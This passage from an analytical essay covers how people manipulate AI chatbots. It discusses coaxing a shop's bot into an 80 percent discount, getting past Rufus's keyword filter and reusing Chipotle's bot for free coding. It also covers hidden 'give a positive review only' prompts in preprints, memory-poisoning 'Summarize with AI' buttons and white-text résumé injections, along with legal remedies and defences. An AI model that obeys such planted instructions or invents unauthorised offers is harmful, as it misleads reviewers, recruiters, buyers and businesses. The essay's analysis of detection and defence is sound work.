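The company said that it had run an AI element successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update. An update could explain the swearing, but it less obviously explains why Beauchamp, before he did any probing, could not reach anyone who could answer an ordinary customer's question.

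This makes DPD's case harder to dismiss than Fullpath's. Horwitz could argue that the people who embarrassed his bot were not shoppers, but Beauchamp was the sort of person DPD's bot was meant to serve. A plain complaint about a lost parcel would probably have reached very few people. The swearing drew attention to his complaint but did not get him the parcel. TechInformed reported that Beauchamp later told ITV he had heard only that DPD had sent it back.

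### Free code from fast-food chatbots

By 2026 the joke White had started was so familiar that people could tell it without a working exploit. That spring, LinkedIn posts and videos claimed that users had got McDonald's customer service bot to debug Python code. "Stop paying $20 a month for Claude," one post advised, nearly the same pitch the Threads user had made for the Chevrolet bot. In a summary of the trend, Grok, the chatbot built into X, reported 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes.

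A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that McDonald's believed the images were fake. This isn't conclusive, because the source was anonymous and evidently had access to McDonald's side of the story. But the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so together they amount to only one piece of evidence.

A nearly identical claim had circulated in March about Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, told the trade publication *CIO* that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't code. Her statement seemed to settle the matter, although CX Foundation (2026) had treated the exploit as real and reported that Chipotle had since tightened the bot's restrictions.

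In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* cast doubt on the denial by reporting that developers had got Pepper to write code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how to use the bot from outside Chipotle's website. Another, Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, connected it to a coding program that he named ChipotlAI Max and decorated in the chain's colours. Chipotle then changed its system to stop this. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that earlier viral posts had given him the idea and that he had hoped for a marketing collaboration with Chipotle, which never contacted him.

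Evans may have been right that someone doctored the image she was asked about, but Pepper probably could write code. Her claim that it couldn't is hard to reconcile with Dezendorf's project. Gizmodo's article relies heavily on the developers' own accounts and doesn't describe an independent test, but a program that other people can download and run is much better evidence than a picture. Chipotle would also have had little reason to change a system that nobody could misuse.

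A reader who saw only the viral posts could not have told the two restaurants apart. Someone who wants attention needs a convincing image, which will get about as many likes whether or not the bot really produced it. For such a person, *p* is the chance that the image is believable. A company can make genuine failures less likely by improving its bot, but that doesn't stop a forger, who can choose a company whose bot has no such flaw.

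Screenshots of the Chevrolet bot could have been fake too, and The Autopian cautioned at the time that it had not been able to confirm them. Horwitz removed most of the doubt when he admitted, against his own interest, that people had gamed his bot into pricing a car at a dollar. Chipotle's denial carries less weight because it served the company's interest.

### Whether the stunts warn people or mislead them

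The case for the pranksters is that they showed many people a real weakness in chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* lists the one-dollar Tahoe as an incident that shows how easily people can manipulate these systems and why humans need to oversee them. A dealer who would never read a paper on prompt injection could understand Bakke's screenshot in seconds. The prank also gave Fullpath many attacks to learn from, and the company tightened its bots across several hundred dealerships. Nobody was hurt, and the dealer's main loss was its chat window. The Autopian sensibly concluded that a business should have mischievous people test its chatbot before the public does.

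But the stunts gave the public a poor idea of what had gone wrong. The selection effect made it look as if the bot usually gave in, when it usually refused. The joke also depended on treating a chat message as a sale, though nothing suggests that the bot could transfer a car to anyone. And once such stunts were popular, fake ones could seem credible too. Restaurants already had a problem with invented stories. Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* describes a false claim about a Chipotle price rise that users reshared 12,000 times in February 2026 and that reached Fox News.

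A genuine screenshot of an exploit is still a useful warning because it proves that a failure can happen, which an operator needs to know when deciding what a bot may promise. But one screenshot gives almost no information about how often the failure happens, so it is a bad basis for judging which company's bot is safer. A fake screenshot doesn't prove that the failure can happen at all, and it makes the next genuine report easier to deny.

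The larger weakness of these stunts as warnings is that people share what is funny. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a brake light has nothing amusing to post and may not know the answer was wrong. Someone judging by viral screenshots would therefore overestimate how often chatbots sell cars for a dollar, and probably underestimate how often they fail people who are not trying to trick them. Beauchamp's missing parcel was that kind of failure, and it became news only because the chatbot swore.

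## The 80 percent discount and customers who probe to save money

Some people who manipulate a company's chatbot do want the goods, unlike Chris Bakke, whose one-dollar Tahoe was a joke. On February 6, 2026, the owner of a small UK business asked for help on Reddit's LegalAdviceUK forum. A customer had got his website's chatbot to offer an 80 percent discount, placed an order of more than £8,000 and threatened to sue if the shop didn't honour it.

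According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026), the chatbot mainly answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had run without trouble for more than six months. Then one customer talked to it for an hour, praising its arithmetic and steering the conversation towards discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot invented a code for 25 percent off and later raised the discount to 80 percent.

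The shop's checkout rejected the code. Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer then paid a deposit and put the code in the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid. The customer refused the cancellation and gave the owner three days to honour the order or face a small claims action, according to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*.

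The only sources for the story are one anonymous post and the owner's follow-up comments. Outlets from Hong Kong to Ukraine repeated it without naming the shop or getting the customer's side. The owner was asking for legal help and had reason to stress how hard the customer had pushed. Three days after the post, Sing Tao Headline reported that it was unclear whether the customer would go ahead and sue.

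The post also leaves unclear whether £8,000 was the price before or after the 80 percent discount. If it was the discounted price, the full price was £40,000.

| | £8,000 is the price before the discount | £8,000 is the price after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | £8,000 | £40,000 |
| Customer pays | £1,600 | £8,000 |
| Customer saves | £6,400 | £32,000 |

The smaller saving, £6,400, is more likely. The Ukrainian site dev.ua describes the order as £8,000 worth of goods. The small claims limit in England and Wales is normally £10,000, which would rule out a claim for a lost saving of £32,000 but not one for £6,400, although the customer may not have known this. The owner's complaint that he would lose thousands on materials alone is consistent with either figure.

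In the incentive test, *p* is the chance that the bot agrees to the discount. *V* is *h* × £6,400, where *h* is the chance that the customer then gets the goods at that price, because the shop gives in or a court orders it to. Suppose the customer valued the hour at £20, was sure the bot would agree and risked no penalty. The hour was worth spending if *h* was more than £20 ÷ £6,400, or about 0.3 percent. One shop's refusal will therefore not deter the next customer, who needs only a slim hope that another shop will honour the discount.

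### When a chatbot's promise binds a shop

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. In English law, a price on a website is usually only an invitation to customers to make an offer. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and the shop can reject it. HC Solicitors (2017) explain that, depending on the shop's terms, the contract may form when the customer pays, when the shop confirms the order or when the goods arrive. An automatic confirmation email may not count as acceptance.

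Unlike a price tag, a chatbot can promise a particular discount to a particular customer. A court might treat that promise as an offer, which the customer accepted by ordering. The owner could reply that the bot was discussing a hypothetical order and that the checkout, where the shop takes orders, had rejected the code. On that view, the customer proposed a price by typing the code into the comments, and the owner rejected it. The deposit helps the customer only if payment formed the contract under the shop's terms, and even then the two sides could dispute which price they had agreed on.

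The owner can't get out of the discount just by pointing out that no human approved it. An Ohio statute reproduced by Trellis allows a person and an "electronic agent" to form a contract. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes the same approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws on which the General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2024. Under Article 7, a business cannot disown what its automated system did merely because the outcome was unexpected.

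The customer's best argument is probably apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an employer can be bound by a deal it never allowed if it led customers to believe that an employee could make it. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this to chatbots, since a company chooses to put its own brand on the chat window and customers cannot see what the bot's instructions permit. She adds that companies would have a reason to deploy cheap, unreliable bots if they could disown the bots' promises. According to dev.ua, the UK shop's bot could also register orders, which makes it look more like something that can agree on terms.

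This argument is much weaker for what the customer did after the checkout rejected the code. He then had a clear sign that the bot could not grant discounts, but went ahead anyway. Hinojosa concedes that the customer's actions make this case more straightforward than most.

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled that a chatbot's promise of compensation was not binding. A man had asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued for nearly ¥10,000. The court held that an AI system cannot independently make "legally binding expressions of intent" and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak on its behalf, Sixth Tone reported. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Liang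 of the law firm Gowling WLG, who adds that companies still need to give users clear warnings.

A shop would be unwise to rely on this ruling, even in China. The app's developer had nothing to sell in a conversation about universities, while a shop installs a chatbot to deal with its own customers.

### When the buyer knows it is a mistake

Even if the bot made an offer, English law does not let a buyer "snap it up" knowing it is a mistake. The law firm Travers Smith describes a case in which a Mr Longley asked the bookmaker Paddy Power for a £1,300 bet and later claimed to have placed one of £13,000. The judge found no contract for the larger bet, because nothing in the conversation amounted to an offer of one and Longley understood that Paddy Power meant to accept only £1,300.

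The law is less settled on whether a contract also fails when the buyer didn't know about the mistake but should have. The judge in Longley's case discussed the test for mistake, but her decision didn't depend on those remarks, so they don't bind later courts. Under Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, a customer may not rely on an automated system's action if the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the customer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it. The drafters put this article in square brackets, so it is less firm than the rest of the model law.

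The UK customer has a weak case on either test. Few people would believe that a small shop had knowingly agreed to sell £8,000 of goods for £1,600, at a loss, after an hour's chat at night. He would have had a stronger case if he had stopped at a 25 percent discount, worth £2,000, and the checkout had accepted the code, since shops do sometimes offer that much.

The buyer's role in causing the mistake matters mainly as evidence of what he believed. Haggling is legal, and a customer who charms a human manager into a discount can keep it. But someone who spends an hour getting a bot to raise its offer will struggle to convince a judge that he thought the owner wanted to give him that discount. The chat log would normally help a customer prove what a company promised, but here it would help the owner.

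A shop could also normally undo the sale for misrepresentation if a customer falsely told a human assistant that the manager had approved 80 percent off. It is less clear whether it could do so if the customer told the same lie to a machine. Young (2026) observes in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. She is concerned with chatbots that mislead people, but the same difficulty arises when a customer misleads a chatbot, because the owner was asleep or at home and nobody at the shop believed what the customer typed. Flattery probably wouldn't count as misrepresentation anyway.

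No published ruling appears to have enforced a promise that a customer obtained by manipulating a chatbot. The Hangzhou court refused to enforce even a promise the user had not sought. English judges have also been unsympathetic to people who exploit errors in dealings between humans. In April 2026, a London judge ruled that a UK appliance company could not use a clear error in a supply contract to win more than £100 million from a Chinese manufacturer (Austin, *Fridge Camera Buyer Can't Use Contract Mix-Up To Win £100M*, 2026).

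### Two customers who did not trick anyone

Customers do better when they honestly believe the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares on the day his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

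The tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation, so he did not have to prove that the chatbot had made a contract. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement and that this had cost him money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

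Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers seems to have made two $10 slips in his arithmetic, and the itemised fares in his decision give damages of $670.88.)

The UK customer would have trouble using the same argument. He could hardly claim to have relied on the code after the checkout rejected it. He also seems to have lost nothing except his time, because the owner refunded the deposit, whereas Moffatt had taken flights he would not otherwise have booked.

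*Moffatt* does not bind English courts, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects them to take a similar approach. *Moffatt* is still the leading case. PYMNTS's July survey of the law, *Courts to Companies* (2026), began with this small claims decision, which was by then more than two years old.

Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes how a BMW dealership's chatbot offered Canadian car owner Zack Giacomelli $27,162.79 Canadian for his X3, enough to pay off his loan. The dealer soon withdrew the offer but reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, and Giacomelli got his money without going to court. According to The Drive, the sales manager told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the bot to mistake what Giacomelli owed for what the dealership would pay. Hughes reports that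 only humans now make offers at the dealership.

Giacomelli had not tricked the bot, and the price was plausible, so he had little reason to suspect an error. The dealer might have won in court by proving the price was a mistake, but it would have had to explain to the public why a customer should lose his sale because of the dealer's own confusion. An anonymous shop does not face that pressure. Many people who commented on the UK case sided with the customer, mostly because they disliked seeing a bot replace a worker, but they had no way to boycott a business they could not identify.

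### Free answers from Amazon's Rufus

Other customers save money by using a shop's bot instead of paying for an AI subscription. Fake screenshots make some reports of this hard to trust, but the evidence is better for Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon launched in 2024. An Amazon executive told Axios that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026).

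In late 2025, Reddit users discovered that Amazon's Rufus ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. They claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to keep conversations about shopping and that they could get past it, Fast Company reported. By March 6, 2026, someone on X was recommending Rufus as a way to "Use Claude for free", with a screenshot of it answering a technical question about robotics.

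Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports weaker results than its title suggests. The reporter got Rufus to compare two families of computer chips on his first attempt. When he asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Rufus began to answer but broke off, and his other attempts failed. A reader pointed out that shopping assistants are meant to compare products. The article also mentions a Reddit user who thought Rufus was extremely hard to break and not worth the effort.

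These users may not have been getting the model they wanted either. Amazon says that software sends each question to one of several models, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model trained on its store. Similar questions could therefore get answers of very different quality, which may be why users disagreed about which model Rufus ran on. The limits of proper use are also unclear, because Amazon's examples of suitable questions include the weather in Rome in April.

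An operator that rents a model usually pays the supplier for each token the model reads or writes, whether the question is about spades or Python. Amazon is a partial exception because it runs Rufus through Bedrock, its own service for renting out models, but it still has to provide the computers and presumably pays Anthropic for Claude. It can recover the cost only from shareholders or other customers. In LLMjacking, a thief uses stolen credentials to run up the victim's bill, but a Rufus user needs only the chat window that Amazon offers to every shopper.

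In an example with invented prices, an operator pays $15 per million tokens, so a 2,000-token answer costs it 3 cents. Someone who asks 20 such questions a day costs the operator 60 cents a day, or $18 a month, nearly the price of a $20 subscription. If 300,000 people did this, one in a thousand of Rufus's users in 2025, the bill would be $5.4 million a month.

The user gains less than the subscription price, because free versions of Claude and other chatbots already exist. Tom's Hardware suggested Rufus mainly for people who had used up their free allowance, so *V* is the value of some extra answers from a bot that may stop halfway through. But *c* is a few seconds of typing, and *qL* is close to zero unless Amazon closes the accounts of people who use Rufus this way.

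Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026. Neither Axios nor Amazon links this to misuse.

### What a shop can do about it

A customer who talks a chatbot into a discount still needs the shop to honor it after the chat, so the shop has time to refuse. Someone who uses the chatbot for free computing gets what they want as soon as it answers. Some remedies therefore work against only one of these groups.

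| Remedy | Which term changes | Does it stop free use of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the bot no authority over prices, and tell customers so | *V* falls, because a customer can no longer claim to have believed the promise | No |
| Have ordinary software check discount codes | *V* falls, because an invented code is worthless at the checkout | No |
| Require a human to approve discounts | *V* falls, and *q* rises if the person reads the chat | No |
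| Restrict the bot to a narrow set of subjects | *p* falls | Partly |
| Limit messages, or the length of answers | *c* rises with a cap on messages, and *V* falls with a cap on length | Partly |

By the owner's account, the UK shop already had most of the protection it needed against a discount hunter. The bot had no authority over money, the checkout rejected the invented code, and every discount required human approval. The owner kept his goods, but he still had to deal with an angry customer and the threat of a claim. The shop seems to have lacked a notice in the chat window saying that only staff could grant discounts.

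Hinojosa would give such a notice little weight, because she thinks boilerplate disclaimers should not defeat a customer's reliance on an official channel. That is reasonable for a vague warning that the bot may make mistakes, because someone like Moffatt would still have to guess which statements to trust. A specific notice that the bot cannot give discounts is different, because the customer learns this before relying on the promise.

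Checking codes in software is the best of these remedies for most shops. It doesn't inconvenience honest customers, and it works however persuasive the prober is. The shop should also make sure that nobody can get around the check by typing a code into a comments box. Human approval is slower, since someone who asks for a legitimate discount at 10 p.m. may have to wait until morning, and humans make mistakes too, as the BMW dealer found. Human approval makes more sense for unusual orders than for every voucher.

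Limiting a bot to shopping questions is harder for Amazon than for a garden shop. Amazon sells computer chips, textbooks and robot parts, so a shopper could ask about any of these, and a strict filter would turn some shoppers away. Fast Company describes Amazon's bot, Rufus, refusing to help someone find a basic item of clothing but then listing places to get dangerous chemicals, so a filter can annoy customers without stopping the worst requests.

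A company that limits the length of chats and answers doesn't have to decide which requests count as shopping. Few shoppers need an hour of conversation or a 2,000-token answer, while people who want code often need both. A cap on messages might have ended the UK customer's chat before the discount reached 80 percent.

A company could also accept the loss. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on good service, which could bring in more revenue. At 3 cents an answer, a shop with a few curious visitors would waste money by hiring someone to stop them. Automated use is harder to ignore, because software can send thousands of questions a day. The program that connected Chipotle's bot to a coding tool also gave other people a "playbook" for doing the same to other companies' bots, according to Gizmodo. A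 shop that tolerates the occasional freeloader therefore still needs a cap on what any one visitor can use.

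## Hidden instructions that promote papers, products and job applicants

A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount leaves a chat log that the shop can read. Other people plant text for an AI system that somebody else is using, as the spade manufacturer did with its review. They deceive a reviewer, buyer or recruiter who never notices the text.

That person doesn't know there is anything to complain about, and whoever planted the text has no reason to post a screenshot. The public therefore hears about hidden text mainly when someone was careless or somebody went looking for it. This is the opposite of the selection effect in the Chevrolet story, where the public saw mostly the stunts that worked.

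### The preprints that asked for praise

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, research papers posted online before formal peer review, contained hidden messages to AI tools. The authors had used white or tiny type to tell any AI reader to "give a positive review only" or to leave out the paper's weaknesses. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States, according to *'Positive review only'* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of the article. Most of the papers were about computer science, and all were on the preprint site arXiv.

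Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal *Nature* then counted 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei's count of papers was nearly the same, but its count of institutions differed, probably because it included only those of lead authors.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts by searching arXiv for typical phrases. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied from one another. *Nature* traced the idea to a November 2024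 post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested hiding "some extra guidance" for AI reviewers.

These authors were easy to catch because arXiv lets anyone download a paper's source file and keeps old versions. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) found that the message in a National University of Singapore paper was gone from version 3 but still visible in version 2. Conferences usually receive papers privately, so an author could hide text in the submitted copy and delete it before posting the paper. Lin therefore treats 18 as a lower bound. A search for known phrases also misses authors who worded their instructions differently.

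The Singapore university withdrew its paper from peer review and said it was looking into the matter. A KAIST professor called the message inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

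Nobody has shown that the text helped any of these papers. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised AI reviewers' average score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test, injected text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) notes that early investigations relied on manual inspection or small experiments, so they provide limited evidence about large-scale reviewing.

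### Whether the text was a trap

A Waseda professor told Nikkei that the message was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Some reviewers do use AI. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated up to 21 percent of reviews at top conferences such as ICLR. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, once got a review that still contained the chatbot's offer of a revised version with "improved clarity and structure". Authors often can't do much about such a review, since reviewers are usually anonymous and editors may not replace them.

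Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, a repost from the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an anonymous author whose paper was rejected by a conference for containing hidden text. This author compared hiding the text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it.

A hidden instruction to praise a paper is a poor way to punish or catch reviewers who use chatbots. The reviewer gets a usable review and no sign that anything is wrong, while the author gets a better score. A glowing review doesn't show that the reviewer used a chatbot, because humans write them too, and an author who receives one has good reason not to report it.

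Lin argues that a genuine trap would use a neutral or obviously absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 messages he found instead benefited their authors. When the interviewer raised this, the anonymous author replied that a reviewer would notice an absurd instruction and work around it. That objection is fair, but it doesn't justify asking for praise, since an author could have the model add an inconspicuous marker such as a made-up citation. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a similar approach in one document, whose hidden text was designed to reveal whether a reviewer had used AI.

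ICML's *Publication Ethics* makes the same distinction. It permits hidden text meant to detect AI reviewers but classes text meant to obtain a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer is breaking the rules. It compares this to bribery, where the author commits misconduct even though the reviewer shouldn't take the money. Lin prefers the milder term "questionable research practice" because many authors may have copied the text without much thought. Some may have believed they were helping to detect AI reviewers, but their wording was useless for that purpose.

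### Conferences that hide text themselves

ICML set its own trap in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using language models at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers imposed the ban only on reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The number of possible pairs is

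170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so a reviewer who hadn't used AI would almost never write the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. This was about 1 percent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some help from AI, so the share among those under the ban must have been higher. The trap mainly catches people who paste the whole paper into an AI model and copy out the answer. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time, though adding two harmless phrases is a smaller request than changing a verdict.

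ICML rejected 497 papers because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper had broken the ban. In the incentive test, this sharply raised *L* for reviewers, who had previously risked little. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. ICML was more lenient with authors who had hidden requests for praise in their papers a year earlier, but only because it discovered the requests so late.

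NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer at Leibniz University Hannover, found one in a paper, blamed its authors and initially rejected it. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it. He also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

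NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but wouldn't discuss details for fear of weakening the trap. This secrecy seems hard to justify when it can lead to an unfair review for an honest author. ICML's trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people.

Lin reports that Elsevier bans reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allow limited use if reviewers disclose it. The AAAI conference goes further and gives every paper an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. When AI review is official, authors can no longer claim that their hidden instructions are there to punish reviewers who break the rules, but an AI is certain to read any hidden text. Such conferences therefore have a stronger reason to check every submission for it.

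### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Companies have started to use the same idea in marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Many assistants store facts and preferences for use in later conversations, so a single click could affect advice the visitor asks for weeks later.

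Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. A website owner can add such a button by installing a free plug-in, so *c* is close to zero. Some owners may not have read the request the plug-in sends.

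In the study, Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gives no success rate. In its most alarming example, which is hypothetical, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice. Microsoft also sells software that can search a company's email for these links, so it has some interest in publicising them.

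Researchers could measure the effect by asking an assistant the same buying question many times, with and without the planted memory. The effect is the difference in the share of answers that recommend the company first. If the assistant stores the memory but ignores it, the difference would be near zero. Without this measurement, nobody can say whether the 31 companies gained anything.

Unlike white text in a paper, the button puts its request in the visitor's own message box, so the model may treat it as coming from the user. The visitor could read the request there, but someone who expects a summary may not bother. One of Microsoft's defences separates users' instructions from outside content, but it probably helps less here because the outsider's words arrive as the user's message.

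Microsoft also filters known attacks and says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in its Copilot assistant. Users can view and delete what Copilot has stored, but this only helps those who think to look for a bad memory. Assistants could ask for confirmation before saving anything from a request that arrived through a link, so that the user sees the instruction.

### Hidden text in job applications

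The best evidence on how often people hide text comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. The paper's detector first looked for text that was tiny or nearly the same colour as the page, then used a language model to judge whether the text was meant to manipulate screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent.

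More than 90 percent of these contained no instruction. Applicants hid lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, probably to match keywords. The researchers call this prompt injection too, but the term usually means text that the model reads as an instruction, which this isn't. Some applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen résumés. The study's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions.

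According to the abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the detailed figures show a rise and then a fall. In the dataset that covers the longest period, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, reached about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025. In the other dataset, the number of these résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

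The true rate could be somewhat lower than the 1 percent that Zhang and colleagues call a conservative estimate, or a good deal higher. By their own figures, about 14 percent of the flagged résumés were false alarms. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But if 2 percent of all the résumés that passed had contained some, a sample of 100 would still have included none about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

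In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten résumés from invented applicants for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one of the résumés. When the applicants were equally qualified, a sentence of plain praise moved the résumé up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. A command to rate the applicant above everyone else moved it up 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. The study didn't test whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

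These gains shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and with DeepSeek they approached zero once about 80 percent did. Much of this is arithmetic. Equally qualified applicants start at an average rank of 5.5. If *k* of the ten cheat and take all the top places, their average rank becomes (*k* + 1)/2, so the most they can gain on average is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2

A single cheat can gain at most 4.5 places on average, and with DeepSeek the gain was nearly that large. When there are eight cheats, each can gain at most one place, so the sharp drop in gains doesn't show that the model had become better at ignoring the sentence.

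When one applicant moves up a ranking, others move down, so applicants gain nothing on average if everyone cheats. Even so, an honest applicant who suspects that others are cheating has a reason to join in. The trick works best against honest rivals, and a cheat will usually face them if about 1 percent of real résumés now contain hidden text.

In the same experiment, half the applicants in one pool had ten years' experience and half had five. The command led DeepSeek to move a less experienced applicant up 6.5 places on average. If DeepSeek had originally ranked the pool by experience, an applicant with five years could have risen at most four places without overtaking someone with ten. These numbers come from two models, one job and very simple résumés, so they don't predict what would happen at a real employer.

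Software that looks only at the words may miss hidden text. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two general-purpose detectors found 7 percent or less of the manipulated résumés, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. Comparing what a person sees on the page with what the computer extracts works much better. HireEZ now uses both of the researchers' own detectors, and the cheaper one costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, so recruiters and conferences have little reason to skip the check. Lin recommends a similar one for journals.

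### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

Microsoft compares the planted memories to SEO poisoning, which manipulates search results, and to adware, which forces advertisements on people. The comparison doesn't show what separates poisoning from ordinary promotion. Everybody who writes a CV or a web page tries to make a good impression, and search optimisation has long included harmless work such as adding clear titles.

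When judging an attempt to influence an AI system, it helps to ask whether the person relying on the system can see what the writer did, and whether it gives that person any reason to think better of the paper, product or applicant.

| What the writer does | Visible to the person relying on the AI? | Gives a reason to think better of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a result more clearly | Yes | Yes, because readers can check it more easily |
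| Rewords a paper to suit an AI reviewer's taste | Yes | No |
| Lists real skills in white text | No | Yes |
| Hides a request for praise | No | No |
| Plants a memory through a summary button | Only if they read the request | No |

Hidden praise and planted memories fail on both counts, or very nearly. A different label could easily make the summary button legitimate. If it said "Save us as a preferred source", clicking the button would be much like subscribing to a newsletter, even if the assistant received the same instruction.

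An applicant who lists real skills in white text hasn't lied about them, but has hidden them from the recruiter, who might have asked why they don't appear in the work history. An honest applicant can list the skills in visible text. Hiding text isn't always wrong, however. ICML hid text from reviewers who had promised not to use AI, to check whether they kept that promise rather than to favour any paper.

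Rewording a paper to suit an AI reviewer is the hardest case, because nothing is hidden and nobody could sensibly forbid authors to revise their prose. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a finding that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A paper that scores higher this way is no better as science, but it may displace one whose author did not reword it.

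Whoever relies on an AI reviewer's score is more at fault here than the author. A conference can scan for white text, but not for prose that happens to raise the score. It could measure this effect by having its AI reviewer score several rewrites of the same paper. If the scores differ by more than the gap between acceptance and rejection, the conference shouldn't use them to decide which papers to accept.

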